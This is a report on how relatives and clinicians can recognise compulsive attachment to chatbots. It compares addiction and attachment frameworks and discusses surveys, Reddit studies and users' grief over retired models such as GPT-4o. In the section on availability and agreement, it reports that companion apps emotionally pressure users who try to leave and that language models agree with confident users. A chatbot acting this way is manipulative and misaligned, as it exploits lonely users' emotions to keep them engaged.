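# How families and clinicians can recognise compulsive attachment to conversational AI

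## What compulsive attachment to a chatbot means

A person is compulsively attached to a chatbot when they feel a bond with it and fail to cut back their use, even though that use harms their sleep, work, study or relationships. In this report, a chatbot is a program that converses using a large language model, which is software that composes replies word by word from patterns in vast amounts of text. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for friendship, romance or role-play.

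Compulsive attachment to a chatbot is not an official diagnosis. Psychiatrists work mainly from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, and Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, notes that neither lists a disorder of chatbot use. The nearest entries are gambling disorder, which both manuals recognise, and gaming disorder, which WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe as impaired control over gaming that continues despite harm. DSM-5-TR lists gaming only as a condition for further study. Both editions came out before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the omission is weak evidence about whether a disorder exists. Without an official diagnosis there is no agreed threshold, so research teams set their own and clinicians have to describe the problem without a ready-made label.

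### Heavy use, problematic use, dependence and addiction

Researchers use several terms for problematic chatbot use, often interchangeably, and heavy use is easily mistaken for any of them. The examples of four fictional people show how the terms differ.

Heavy use of a chatbot can be harmless. A retired translator, for example, might spend three hours most evenings writing an adventure serial with one, yet sleep well, see her sister on Sundays, and leave her phone at home during a two-week walking holiday.

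*Problematic use* is any pattern of use that causes distress or functional impairment, whatever the reason for the use. Functional impairment means measurable loss in sleep, study, work, self-care or relationships. For example, a student who dreads his exams asks ChatGPT until three in the morning whether his essays are good enough, then misses his seminars. He feels no attachment to the program, and he stops asking once the exams are over. Anxiety probably drove his use, but it was still problematic because he lost sleep and missed classes.

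*Emotional dependence* means needing the chatbot for comfort or company, with or without loss of control. A widow tells her Replika about her day every night and would dread the evenings without it, but she talks for only twenty minutes, goes to bed on time and still sings in a choir.

*Behavioural addiction* is a disorder in which a person loses control over an activity rather than a substance. Gambling disorder is the standard example. A warehouse worker deletes his role-play app four times in two months and reinstalls it within a day each time. He has had two warnings for lateness and has given up cycling. He swaps the app's characters every few days, and they hardly matter to him. If chatbot addiction exists, it looks roughly like this, though neither of the main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, lists it as a diagnosis.

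Compulsive attachment is what the widow would have if she also had the warehouse worker's failed attempts to stop and his losses.

Vasiliu arranges these conditions as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top, each level containing the one below. The widow does not fit this arrangement, because Vasiliu's own definition of dependence allows for people who have neither lost control nor suffered any clear impairment, and such people cannot also be problematic users. Yan (2026) proposes a better arrangement in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of 51 publications. Yan separates what a person wants from the chatbot (help with tasks, or closeness) from how well the person controls their use. Someone can want closeness and stay in control, or want only help with essays and lose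 control completely. Yan calls the scheme provisional, and nobody has yet tested it on independent data.

The word "dependence" can mislead readers of the studies because the two reviews use it differently. Yan reserves it for cases with impaired control or harm, whereas Vasiliu uses it in a looser sense that would include the widow. The looser sense matches everyday speech, in which people can depend on a friend or a morning walk without being ill. The two reviews agree that frequent use does not amount to a disorder, and Yan says the same of attachment.

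### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

A companion app is a chatbot product for friendship, romance or role-play. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) identifies these apps by how their makers advertise them; Replika's app-store page offers a "romantic partner or mentor". The paper cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. A new Replika user answers a long questionnaire about personal wishes and mental health, then designs a single companion, which appears as an animated figure in its own room. The companion also has a "diary", which adds to the illusion that it stays active while the app is closed. Users of Nomi, a rival app, start by describing a character in free text, and the app offers voice calls, images and group chats.

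General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are meant for any task, from tax questions to recipes. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) distinguishes AI companions from assistants by their conversations: companions reply with empathy while assistants stay neutral, they have no specific task to finish, and their makers build them for long-term bonds.

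In research that De Freitas summarises, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while ChatGPT users rated theirs with ChatGPT below every human relationship. One might conclude that attachment is a problem with companion apps and that assistants are fairly safe.

People also form deep bonds with chatbots that were not designed for romance. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The partner was ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. These figures cannot be read as market shares, because Replika users have their own forum and the two language models compared for sorting the posts agreed only moderately. The relationship developed unintentionally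 from practical work with the chatbot in 10.2% of cases, while 6.5% of people had gone looking for a companion.

These findings are compatible. The typical ChatGPT user feels no closeness to it, but ChatGPT has so many users that a small minority of them can outnumber the devoted users of a specialised app. An assistant also has most of the features that De Freitas credits with producing attachment (replies that respond to the user, apparent empathy, validation, no judgement, constant availability), even when someone opens it to fix a spreadsheet.

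Losing an assistant can hurt people who are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, some users campaigned to get it back. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,482 posts from that campaign, which found that users mourned the old model's personality even though its successor was more capable. De Freitas reports that users reacted to OpenAI's update much as Replika's users did when it removed erotic role-play, but less strongly. This fits the idea that bonds with general assistants and with companion apps differ more in average strength than in kind.

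### How common it is to use a chatbot for company

Talking to a chatbot for company is now ordinary, especially among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship (Gault, November 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

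At most 7% of the sample lacked a strong in-person friend. Even if all of them used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so roughly four in five or more had such a friend. However, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use led to loneliness, or something else caused both.

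OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, gives the fullest picture for adults. For the survey, directed by Rainie and Husser (2026), a polling firm screened about 4,000 US adults in May 2026 and questioned the 1,000 who used AI for social or emotional purposes. That group represents 27% of US adults who use the internet, but it includes anyone who asks a chatbot for amusement. Answers to the narrower questions give a better sense of proportion, and multiplying each percentage by 27% gives the share of all US adult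 internet users.

| Answer | Share of the 1,000 | Approximate share of all US adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Consider their AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it | 24% | 6% |
| Have used it when feeling lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 11% | 3% |
| Have used it for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

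Afterwards, 77% of the group often or sometimes felt better, and 16% often or sometimes felt worse. Six per cent said the bot sometimes discouraged them from talking with other people. These figures do not measure compulsive attachment, which requires loss of control and harm as well as fondness. Someone who would miss a chatbot a lot may be in the same position as the widow.

Harm is harder to count. In the Reddit posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence and 71.0% reported no negative effects. But people who post in a forum for AI relationships are unlikely to be representative of chatbot users, and those whom the relationship has hurt may have left. Estimates of dependence or addiction in other groups vary widely with the questionnaire and the sample, up to about a third of the students in one small study that Vasiliu cites.

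*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. This is consistent with the surveys, because they count people rather than messages. Someone who sends fifty messages about work and one about a quarrel with a sister counts in a survey as a person who uses AI for personal matters, but only one of their fifty-one messages is personal.

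### Who is in a position to notice

Most conversations with a chatbot take place in private. Newsday, reporting on the Elon survey, gave this as a reason why chatbot use is harder to study than social media. Relatives, clinicians and developers each see part of what happens, and what they see overlaps less than one would hope.

A relative, which here includes a partner or anyone else close to the person, may notice lights on at three in the morning, meals eaten upstairs and visits that stop. A relative also remembers what the person was like a year ago, but usually cannot see what the person said to the chatbot. In the Elon survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that many forum members hid the relationship from family and friends. Partners have reason to be interested too, because Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a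 survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Checking a phone for a companion app would miss a great deal, because 83% of the Elon group had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI.

A clinician can ask whether the person has tried to stop, what happened when they did, and whether they had depression or anxiety before they started using the chatbot. The clinician can also check for other conditions that would explain the same behaviour. But clinicians see only the people who come to them or are brought in, and they depend heavily on what those people choose to tell them. Vasiliu warns that current diagnostic methods often fail to show whether problematic internet use stems from another disorder or is a problem in its own right.

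The developer, the company that runs the chatbot, has logs of when, for how long and about what a person talks. Its staff could in principle see a user's sessions grow from one hour a night to five, or read a message in which the user admits to having tried to quit. A fifth of the Elon group had themselves used AI to assess whether their use was healthy or dependent. Staff cannot tell from the logs whether someone awake at 3 a.m. has lost a job or works a night shift. The logs may also miss some of a person's chatbot use, since 47% of the group regularly used more than one chatbot.

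### Three views of the same behaviour

Researchers also disagree about what compulsive attachment is. Some regard it as a behavioural addiction, a failure of control similar to gambling disorder. Others, including De Freitas, regard it as an attachment in the psychological sense, a bond with a source of comfort and safety that can become dysfunctional, as bonds between people can. Still others think most heavy use is either a habit or a symptom of a problem that predates the chatbot, such as depression or social anxiety.

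## The case for calling it a behavioural addiction

The argument that people can become addicted to a chatbot builds on gambling disorder. If people can lose control over betting, they might also lose control over other activities that reward them quickly. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) argue that talking to ChatGPT may be one of them. It responds at once, gives every question a serious answer, refers back to earlier conversations and provides company without the effort of a friendship. They add that relying on ChatGPT for company does not by itself lead to addiction, and they concede that when they wrote, there was not yet enough evidence to support fears of addiction.

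Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, make the stronger claim that chatbot addiction exists and is a new kind of behavioural addiction. Their "AI Genie" is the experience of getting exactly what one wants, on any subject, with almost no effort. They draw on an older theory that people repeat a behaviour both because it brings something pleasant, such as a scene with an admired character, and because it takes away something unpleasant, such as loneliness. They call the reasons people keep coming back "hooks", and a bond with the chatbot is one of several. On this view, the bond explains the app's appeal, much as a love of horses might explain why someone bets on races, and the disorder is the failure to stop.

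### The six components

Studies of chatbot addiction often take their definition from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who described six components of a behavioural addiction:

- *Salience*: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- *Mood modification*: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- *Tolerance*: the person needs more of it to get the same effect.
- *Withdrawal*: the person feels bad when they cannot do it.
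- *Conflict*: it interferes with other parts of life.
- *Relapse*: the person tries to cut down and goes back.

The list includes no minimum duration and no rule about how many components a person must show. Researchers can look for both in the criteria for gaming.

### The criteria for gaming disorder

WHO added gaming disorder to ICD-11 after treatment programmes for it had appeared in many parts of the world. People who want chatbot addiction taken seriously before a manual lists it can cite this precedent. *Gaming disorder* (Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens, 2026), a guide for family doctors, reproduces the full ICD-11 requirements. The person must show all three core features: impaired control over gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and gaming that continues or escalates despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause significant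 distress or functional impairment, and must not be better explained by another mental disorder or a drug.

The behaviour must also last for an extended period, and ICD-11 gives 12 months as an example. A clinician may diagnose sooner, after six months for instance, if the symptoms are severe and the person meets every other requirement. Applied to chatbots, this rule would exclude a teenager who talks to a character all night for six weeks of the summer holidays, though his parents would still have reason to worry about his sleep.

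In ICD-11, impaired control over gaming can involve when a person starts, how often, how long and how intensely they play, whether they can stop, and in what setting they do it. With a chatbot, a sister might notice that her brother tells it "five more minutes" at eleven at night and is still typing at two, or that he types under the table at their grandmother's birthday lunch.

DSM-5, by contrast, uses nine criteria for what it calls internet gaming disorder. *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* lists them: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, failed attempts to stop or reduce, loss of interest in other activities, excessive gaming despite negative consequences, deceiving others about it, gaming to escape a bad mood, and lost or endangered relationships, jobs or education. A diagnosis requires at least five within 12 months.

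Meeting any five criteria is enough to qualify, which allows 256 combinations, and two people can qualify while sharing only one criterion. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* reports this variety as a major criticism of the rule, but adds that most DSM-5 diagnoses have the same problem.

The rule is riskier still when the activity resembles a relationship. A sixteen-year-old with a secret girlfriend may think about her all day, mope when they are apart, want more and more time with her, lie to his parents about where he has been, and go to her when he is sad. He would meet five criteria, but DSM-5 also requires significant distress or impairment for a diagnosis. Anyone who applies the nine criteria to chatbot use needs to apply that requirement too.

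The lists overlap heavily. The table below combines them and gives an example of each sign that another person could notice in someone's chatbot use. "Additional" marks features that ICD-11 describes but does not require.

| Sign | Where it appears | What another person might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Griffiths (salience), DSM-5, ICD-11 (additional, as cravings) | Reaches for the chatbot on waking; brings its characters into unrelated conversations |
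| Escape from bad moods | Griffiths (mood modification), DSM-5 | Goes straight to the chatbot after a quarrel or a bad mark |
| Tolerance | Griffiths, DSM-5, ICD-11 (additional) | Sessions lengthen over months, or one character becomes ten |
| Withdrawal | Griffiths, DSM-5, ICD-11 (additional) | Becomes tearful, anxious or aggressive when the service is down or a parent takes the phone |
| Failed attempts to cut back | Griffiths (relapse), DSM-5, ICD-11 (core, as impaired control) | Deletes the app and reinstalls it; breaks limits that they set themselves |
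| Other interests fade | DSM-5, ICD-11 (core) | Stops drawing, training or seeing friends, and chats in those hours |
| Continues despite harm | DSM-5, ICD-11 (core) | Is up until three again in the week after a warning at work |
| Deception | DSM-5 | Hides the screen; claims to have been asleep |
| Losses | Griffiths (conflict), DSM-5, ICD-11 (as impairment) | Misses classes, fails exams, loses a job or a partner |

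### How an addiction would develop

These criteria describe an existing addiction. Researchers often use the I-PACE (Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution) model to explain how one develops. According to *Merging Theoretical Models and Therapy Approaches*, Brand and colleagues proposed the model for addictive use of particular internet applications, including games, gambling, pornography, shopping and communication. The warehouse worker who keeps reinstalling his role-play app can illustrate its steps.

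1. *Person.* He brings lasting characteristics with him, such as his temperament and any existing mental illness. Suppose he is prone to low moods and finds his workmates hard to talk to.
2. *Affect and cognition.* His supervisor tells him off and he feels humiliated. His attention turns to the app because he expects it to help. *Internet-Communication Disorder*, which applies the model to compulsive online communication, gives examples of such expectations: relief from real-life problems, less loneliness, pleasure.
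3. *Execution.* He could still go cycling. Whether he does depends partly on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back from an urge.
4. *Reward.* He opens the app, enjoys the story and forgets the supervisor for an hour.
5. *Learning.* The next humiliation brings the app to mind faster. *Digital risk perception among middle-aged and older adults in China* describes the resulting cycle: with repetition, cues provoke a stronger response while control over the response weakens.

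Researchers have since updated the model to separate early from late stages. *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions* describes a person acting at first for pleasure or relief and later out of habit. If that is right, someone living with the warehouse worker would first see him turn to the app after bad days and, some months later, open it in every break, whatever the day had been like.

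The model has a weakness here because it includes mental illness among the characteristics a person starts with. Evidence that a heavy user was depressed beforehand therefore fits both the model and the view that heavy use is merely a symptom of depression. Tests of the model on chatbot use are also at an early stage. Yankouskaya and colleagues left the model for future work, and *Exploring College Students’ AI Dependence in Human–AI Collaborative Creation* adapts it to students who make things with AI, which is rather different from talking to a companion every night.

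### What users report on Reddit

In studies published in 2026, three teams looked for signs of addiction in posts on Reddit, a site where people write under pseudonyms in forums on particular topics.

Shen and colleagues searched for forums with words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "dependence". From 14 forums they gathered 794 posts and comments, written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and kept the 334 in which people described their own addictive use. Three coders, who agreed well on a trial batch, found symptoms in 197 entries. Of these, 55% showed salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. One user kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and felt pain in the chest when doing anything else. Two people dreamed of using a chatbot while they were trying to cut down, and one woke up believing they had broken a streak of abstinence.

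These percentages are higher because they exclude 137 entries in which the coders found no symptom to record. Across all 334 entries, the relapse figure falls to 13%. The excluded entries may have lacked symptoms because the writers were discussing how they had quit, or because people also use "addicted" loosely, as they do about crisps and television series.

The coders found three types of addiction:

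- *Escapist role-play* (125 entries): the person is immersed in invented worlds and often prefers them to real life. Some already had a problem with maladaptive daydreaming, meaning fantasy so absorbing that it interferes with daily life.
- *Pseudosocial companion* (86 entries): the person treats the chatbot as a partner, friend or relative. Loneliness was a common background.
- *Epistemic rabbit hole* (13 entries): the person cannot stop asking questions, and may tell themselves that this is productive.

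Shen and colleagues say that most of their cases were role-play. This is true of the 224 cases with a recorded type, but role-play makes up only 37% of all 334 cases. Even so, many people who describe themselves as addicted seem to care more about the story than about any one character.

The best support for the addiction view in this study comes from comparing role-players with companion users. If losing control required a bond, companion users should relapse more often than role-players, but among entries with symptoms, relapse appeared in 23% of the role-play group and 22% of the companion group. The comparison is imperfect because the two types overlap, and the coders sometimes classified a person attached to a character as a role-player because the story dominated the account. Evidence for addiction without any companion or character is weaker, since none of the nine rabbit-hole entries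 with symptoms mentioned relapse.

The types seemed to differ in what helped. Hobbies and substitutes such as writing or drawing, which Shen and colleagues associate mainly with role-play, helped in 18 of 19 entries. Making real friends helped all four companion users who reported on it and none of the three role-players. Seven people are too few to base treatment on, but the pattern is some reason to ask what a person gets from the chatbot before suggesting an alternative.

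In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) searched the Character.AI forum for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", used a language model to pick out writers who appeared to be 13 to 17, and checked the results by hand. One researcher then coded the remaining 318 posts, from 291 accounts, against Griffiths' components of addiction.

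The paper gives a percentage for each code, and most components contain several codes. Because one post can have more than one code, the total for a component lies between the percentage for its most common code and the sum of the percentages for all its codes. The last column shows that range.

| Component | Most common code | Share of posts | Possible share for the whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
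| Conflict | Frustrated at being unable to stop | 18.9% | 18.9–53.8% |
| Salience | Attached to the bots | 13.5% | 13.5–45.3% |
| Withdrawal | Upset by changes to the site | 6.9% | 6.9–10.4% |
| Tolerance | Use began casually and grew | 4.1% | 4.1–5.7% |
| Relapse | Quit and came back | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Mood modification | Uses it to feel better | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Some of these codes are broad. Most of the posts coded as withdrawal came from teenagers upset about site updates, much as fans are upset when a television series is cancelled. Only five posts described lingering thoughts about the characters after quitting. Attachment to the bots counts as salience, so a strong bond raises the addiction figures even if the teenager has not lost control.

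The details in the posts are harder to dismiss. One teenager used the app through every break and lunch hour and had skipped classes to use it. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. A third teenager had given up drawing and writing fan fiction. Ten posts described concern from family or friends.

In a much larger study, *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven forums about AI companions and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between a person and a chatbot. They also used the model to assign each chatbot a role and check for signs of addiction. The chatbot was a friend in 36% of the interactions and a romantic partner in 31%, followed by coach, guardian, therapist and five rarer roles.

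Mood modification was the most common sign across the roles. Salience, which the paper calls "temperament modification", was most common with soulmates (32%) and romantic partners (29%). Disruption of daily life was most common with coaches (25%), followed by guardians (19%) and friends (17%). According to the paper, these percentages show how each role's interactions divide among the signs, so they are more useful for comparing roles than for estimating how many users are addicted.

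The result for coaches is surprising and useful, because a worried parent would probably look for a virtual girlfriend first. But people who treat a chatbot as a coach presumably talk to it about work, study and relationships, so the language model had more chances to find problems in those areas. The model also applied a low standard. One user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was left blushing and distracted at work, which the paper counts as both mood modification and salience. Texting a new partner from the office would meet the same standard. In a check on a small sample, the model's labels for signs of addiction matched human labels 80% of the time.

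### What such posts can establish

These people chose to post and described themselves, so the percentages are shares of posts and cannot be converted into a rate of addiction among users. Someone who chats happily for an hour a day has little reason to write about addiction, and someone who has lost control without realising it has no reason to. The researchers also could not check whether a writer was depressed before the first conversation.

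Another problem is that two of the teams searched for the language of addiction and then sorted the results under the components of addiction. Similarly, a team that searched for "heartbroken" and sorted the results under the stages of grief would have found grief. Finding these components therefore cannot show that addiction describes these people better than attachment does. Namvarpour and colleagues accept that the model may have oversimplified what the teenagers felt and recommend testing it against attachment theory.

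The studies are not fully independent either. Agarwal and colleagues also drew on the Character.AI forum, and both papers include a nearly identical quotation about feeling anxious offline and guilty online. One paper attributes it to a teenager on that forum, and the other to a member of a forum for people with AI boyfriends.

Still, posts like these are good evidence that a problem exists. Shen and colleagues were responding partly to critics who saw too little evidence of real impairment, and 45 of their entries describe failed attempts to cut down. Some writers may exaggerate, but it is unlikely that they all invented such similar and embarrassing stories.

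Shen and colleagues looked for signs of addiction but did not see tolerance in the usual sense of needing ever more time. Users more often broadened their use, by opening more conversations at once or bringing the chatbot new kinds of problems. Anyone who watches only for rising hours may therefore miss the change.

### What to look for

Some signs of addiction are more useful than others. *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (2021) reports how 29 specialists rated the gaming criteria over three rounds. They agreed that tolerance and deception had little diagnostic value, and that neither tolerance nor gaming to escape a bad mood could distinguish problematic players from others. They rated all the ICD-11 requirements highly except declining interest in other activities. Applying their ratings to chatbots involves some guesswork because they were judging games, but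 their view of tolerance agrees with what Shen and colleagues found.

An observer who takes the addiction view should therefore give most weight to failed attempts to stop and to use that continues after the person has lost something they care about because of it. Long hours, secrecy and chatting to cheer oneself up matter less. In *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a news article from her university, UBC, Shen gives simpler advice. She says it is a sign to pause if a chatbot starts replacing sleep, relationships or daily routines.

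Relatives often see the damage before they see any loss of control. Hadinata and colleagues illustrate gaming disorder with an invented law student whose parents fly in because he is failing exams. They find that he has been gaming through the night, drinking at least a dozen beers a day and grieving over a break-up. They could not have known from his marks alone which of these was to blame. With a chatbot, it helps to ask whether the person has tried to cut down and what happened when they did, though someone who has never tried may still have lost control.

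## The case for treating it as an attachment

Researchers who see the problem as an attachment would worry more about whom someone turns to when something goes wrong than about whether they can cut down. In their view, ten minutes a night can matter more than three hours if those ten minutes are the only comfort the person will accept. They would be much more interested in the widow who tells her Replika about her day, even though she goes to bed on time, than in the translator who spends her evenings on an adventure serial.

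### The marks of attachment

Attachment theory began with John Bowlby's work on infants and their caregivers. As De Freitas summarises it, stress or discomfort triggers an innate system that makes people seek out someone who feels safe. Researchers later extended the theory to adult relationships and then to pets, celebrities and objects. An attachment has four defining features, and the evidence that chatbots produce them is uneven.

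- *Seeking closeness.* The person wants to stay near the other. In interviews with 14 Replika users, people described talking to it daily, for minutes or for hours, and some kept the app open while they worked.
- *Turning to the other for comfort.* The person goes to the other when upset and feels better for it. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.
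- *Distress at separation.* The person is sad or anxious when the other is gone, and longs to have them back.
- *A secure base.* Knowing that the other is there gives the person the confidence to go and do things, as a toddler explores a playground while her father sits on the bench. A student who rehearses a difficult phone call with a chatbot and then makes the call is using it this way.

De Freitas argues that bonds with chatbots show all four features of attachment but concedes that the evidence is weakest for the secure base. That weakness matters because *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a bond that offers neither comfort under threat nor a secure base is not an attachment, however close it seems. By that standard, most of the evidence about chatbots shows strong bonds but does not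 prove attachment.

Closeness alone is also an unreliable measure. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their friends, but its sample was 101 volunteers recruited from Replika forums. These volunteers felt about as close to their colleagues as to the apps and brands they used, so they may have been unusually solitary.

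Attachments also differ in quality. Psychologists commonly measure adult attachment on two scales, anxiety and avoidance, as *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains. Anxiously attached people worry about the relationship and keep seeking reassurance, typically because the other person has responded inconsistently. A chatbot always answers, but its memory can fail and an update can change its manner overnight. De Freitas suggests that such changes may induce anxious attachment. Someone anxiously attached to a chatbot might test it every morning by asking for a pet name or the story of how they met, and be unable to start work until it answers correctly.

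### Why availability and agreement can strengthen the bond

De Freitas argues that AI companions attract unusually strong attachments because they combine what people otherwise get from different sources. A friend can understand and reassure, but is sometimes asleep or fed up. A dog can't discuss a quarrel at work, but is nearly always pleased to see its owner.

Suppose a woman argues with her husband at midnight and turns to a chatbot because no one else is available. It tells her that her feelings make sense. She calms down, and after the next argument she opens it sooner. The chatbot's agreement may add to the effect. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) cites research in which language models were most likely to agree with users who sounded confident or emotionally invested, as people generally do after an argument. Talking to her husband, who remembers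 the evening differently, becomes less appealing.

Some companion apps also make it hard to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to say goodbye. One companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages appeal to the urge to look after someone, so a user who logs off loses a source of comfort and also feels they are abandoning somebody. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that these relationships have no natural end. Human friends become less available when they move away or have children, but a companion stays available however long the relationship lasts.

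One experiment partially supports this account. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Those with warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A bond can evidently begin to form on less than an hour a week, which supports the claim that hours of use are a poor guide to attachment.

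However, attachment peaked with moderately warm versions and was lower with the most effusive one. The trial also did not test availability, because everyone had one short session a day. It did not test agreement as such either, because the warmer versions differed in humour, displays of emotion and talk about themselves. The case against constant availability and agreement therefore rests mostly on theory and users' accounts.

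### What happened when people lost their chatbots

Separation is the mark that researchers can observe most easily, because companies keep changing or closing their products.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Users who had received flirtatious replies the day before now got "let's change the subject". They described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company offered to restore the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

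De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Sadness was the most common emotion afterwards, but its lead over anger, fear and surprise could be due to chance. The anger may not reflect grief, since customers can also be angry about losing something they paid for.

To separate mourning from disappointment, the same team asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed over Replika as over a favourite app (both scored 75 out of 100), but to mourn Replika (64) more than an app, a car or a game character. Only a pet scored higher for mourning, at 75. Replika's chief executive helped post the survey, so it probably reached the most devoted users.

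It is hard to tell from this episode whether users were attached or addicted, because the company took away a rewarding activity as well as changing a companion. Losing the activity alone could have upset them, as a gambler would be upset if a casino closed its roulette tables.

The loss of GPT-4o is a cleaner test, since users could still chat to ChatGPT as much as they liked. OpenAI removed the model on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back within days after protests. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the old model's warmth. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company retired it on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

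Attachment was only one reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed the 1,482 posts from August 2025 mentioned earlier, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment ("4o was my safe haven") and 13% described relying on the model for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and others who complained only of uneven performance.

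Still, a craving for chatbot use in general can't easily explain the grief in these posts, because GPT-5 was available. Only 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative, although a campaign to keep a model would naturally attract people who did not want a replacement. One student described GPT-5 to OpenAI's chief executive as "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A defender of the addiction view could reply that smokers are loyal to brands too, but a smoker without their usual brand will generally accept another, and would be unlikely to describe it that way.

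Users have reacted similarly to other closures. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that users held digital funerals when the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023. The researchers consider Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s necessary, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

The largest recent disruption was in China, where new rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules forbid companies to induce emotional dependence and ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Before the deadline, several large services restricted or retired user-created characters, while others continued with adjustments. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied 89 posts and more than 3,000 comments and replies about the changes. Many users saved their conversations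 and tried to rebuild the companion elsewhere, but the records did not necessarily restore the shared memories or the familiar manner.

Users who move to a newer model can lose that one too. OpenAI said complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1's personality, but *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

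These episodes are good evidence that some people form bonds with a particular chatbot. They do not show that those people had lost control or come to harm while the chatbot was available, since the widow would also grieve if she lost her Replika.

### Grief or withdrawal

In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) propose the term "AI discontinuation effects" for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when a chatbot that supports someone's mental health suddenly disappears or gets worse. The term covers reactions to "zombie AI", a program that still runs but no longer behaves as it did. They compare the experience with therapy that ends badly. Clients who agree on an ending with their counsellor tend to feel ready for it, while those whose counsellor ends it for them are more often disappointed and worried. This is still a proposal,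 and nobody knows how common or lasting the effects are.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish grief for a lost chatbot companion from addiction-like distress at using one less. Both can involve tears, poor sleep and attempts to get the chatbot back, so a relative cannot tell which it is from the distress alone. No one has tested a method for separating them in chatbot users, but the two ideas lead to different expectations.

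| Question | Grief more likely | Withdrawal more likely |
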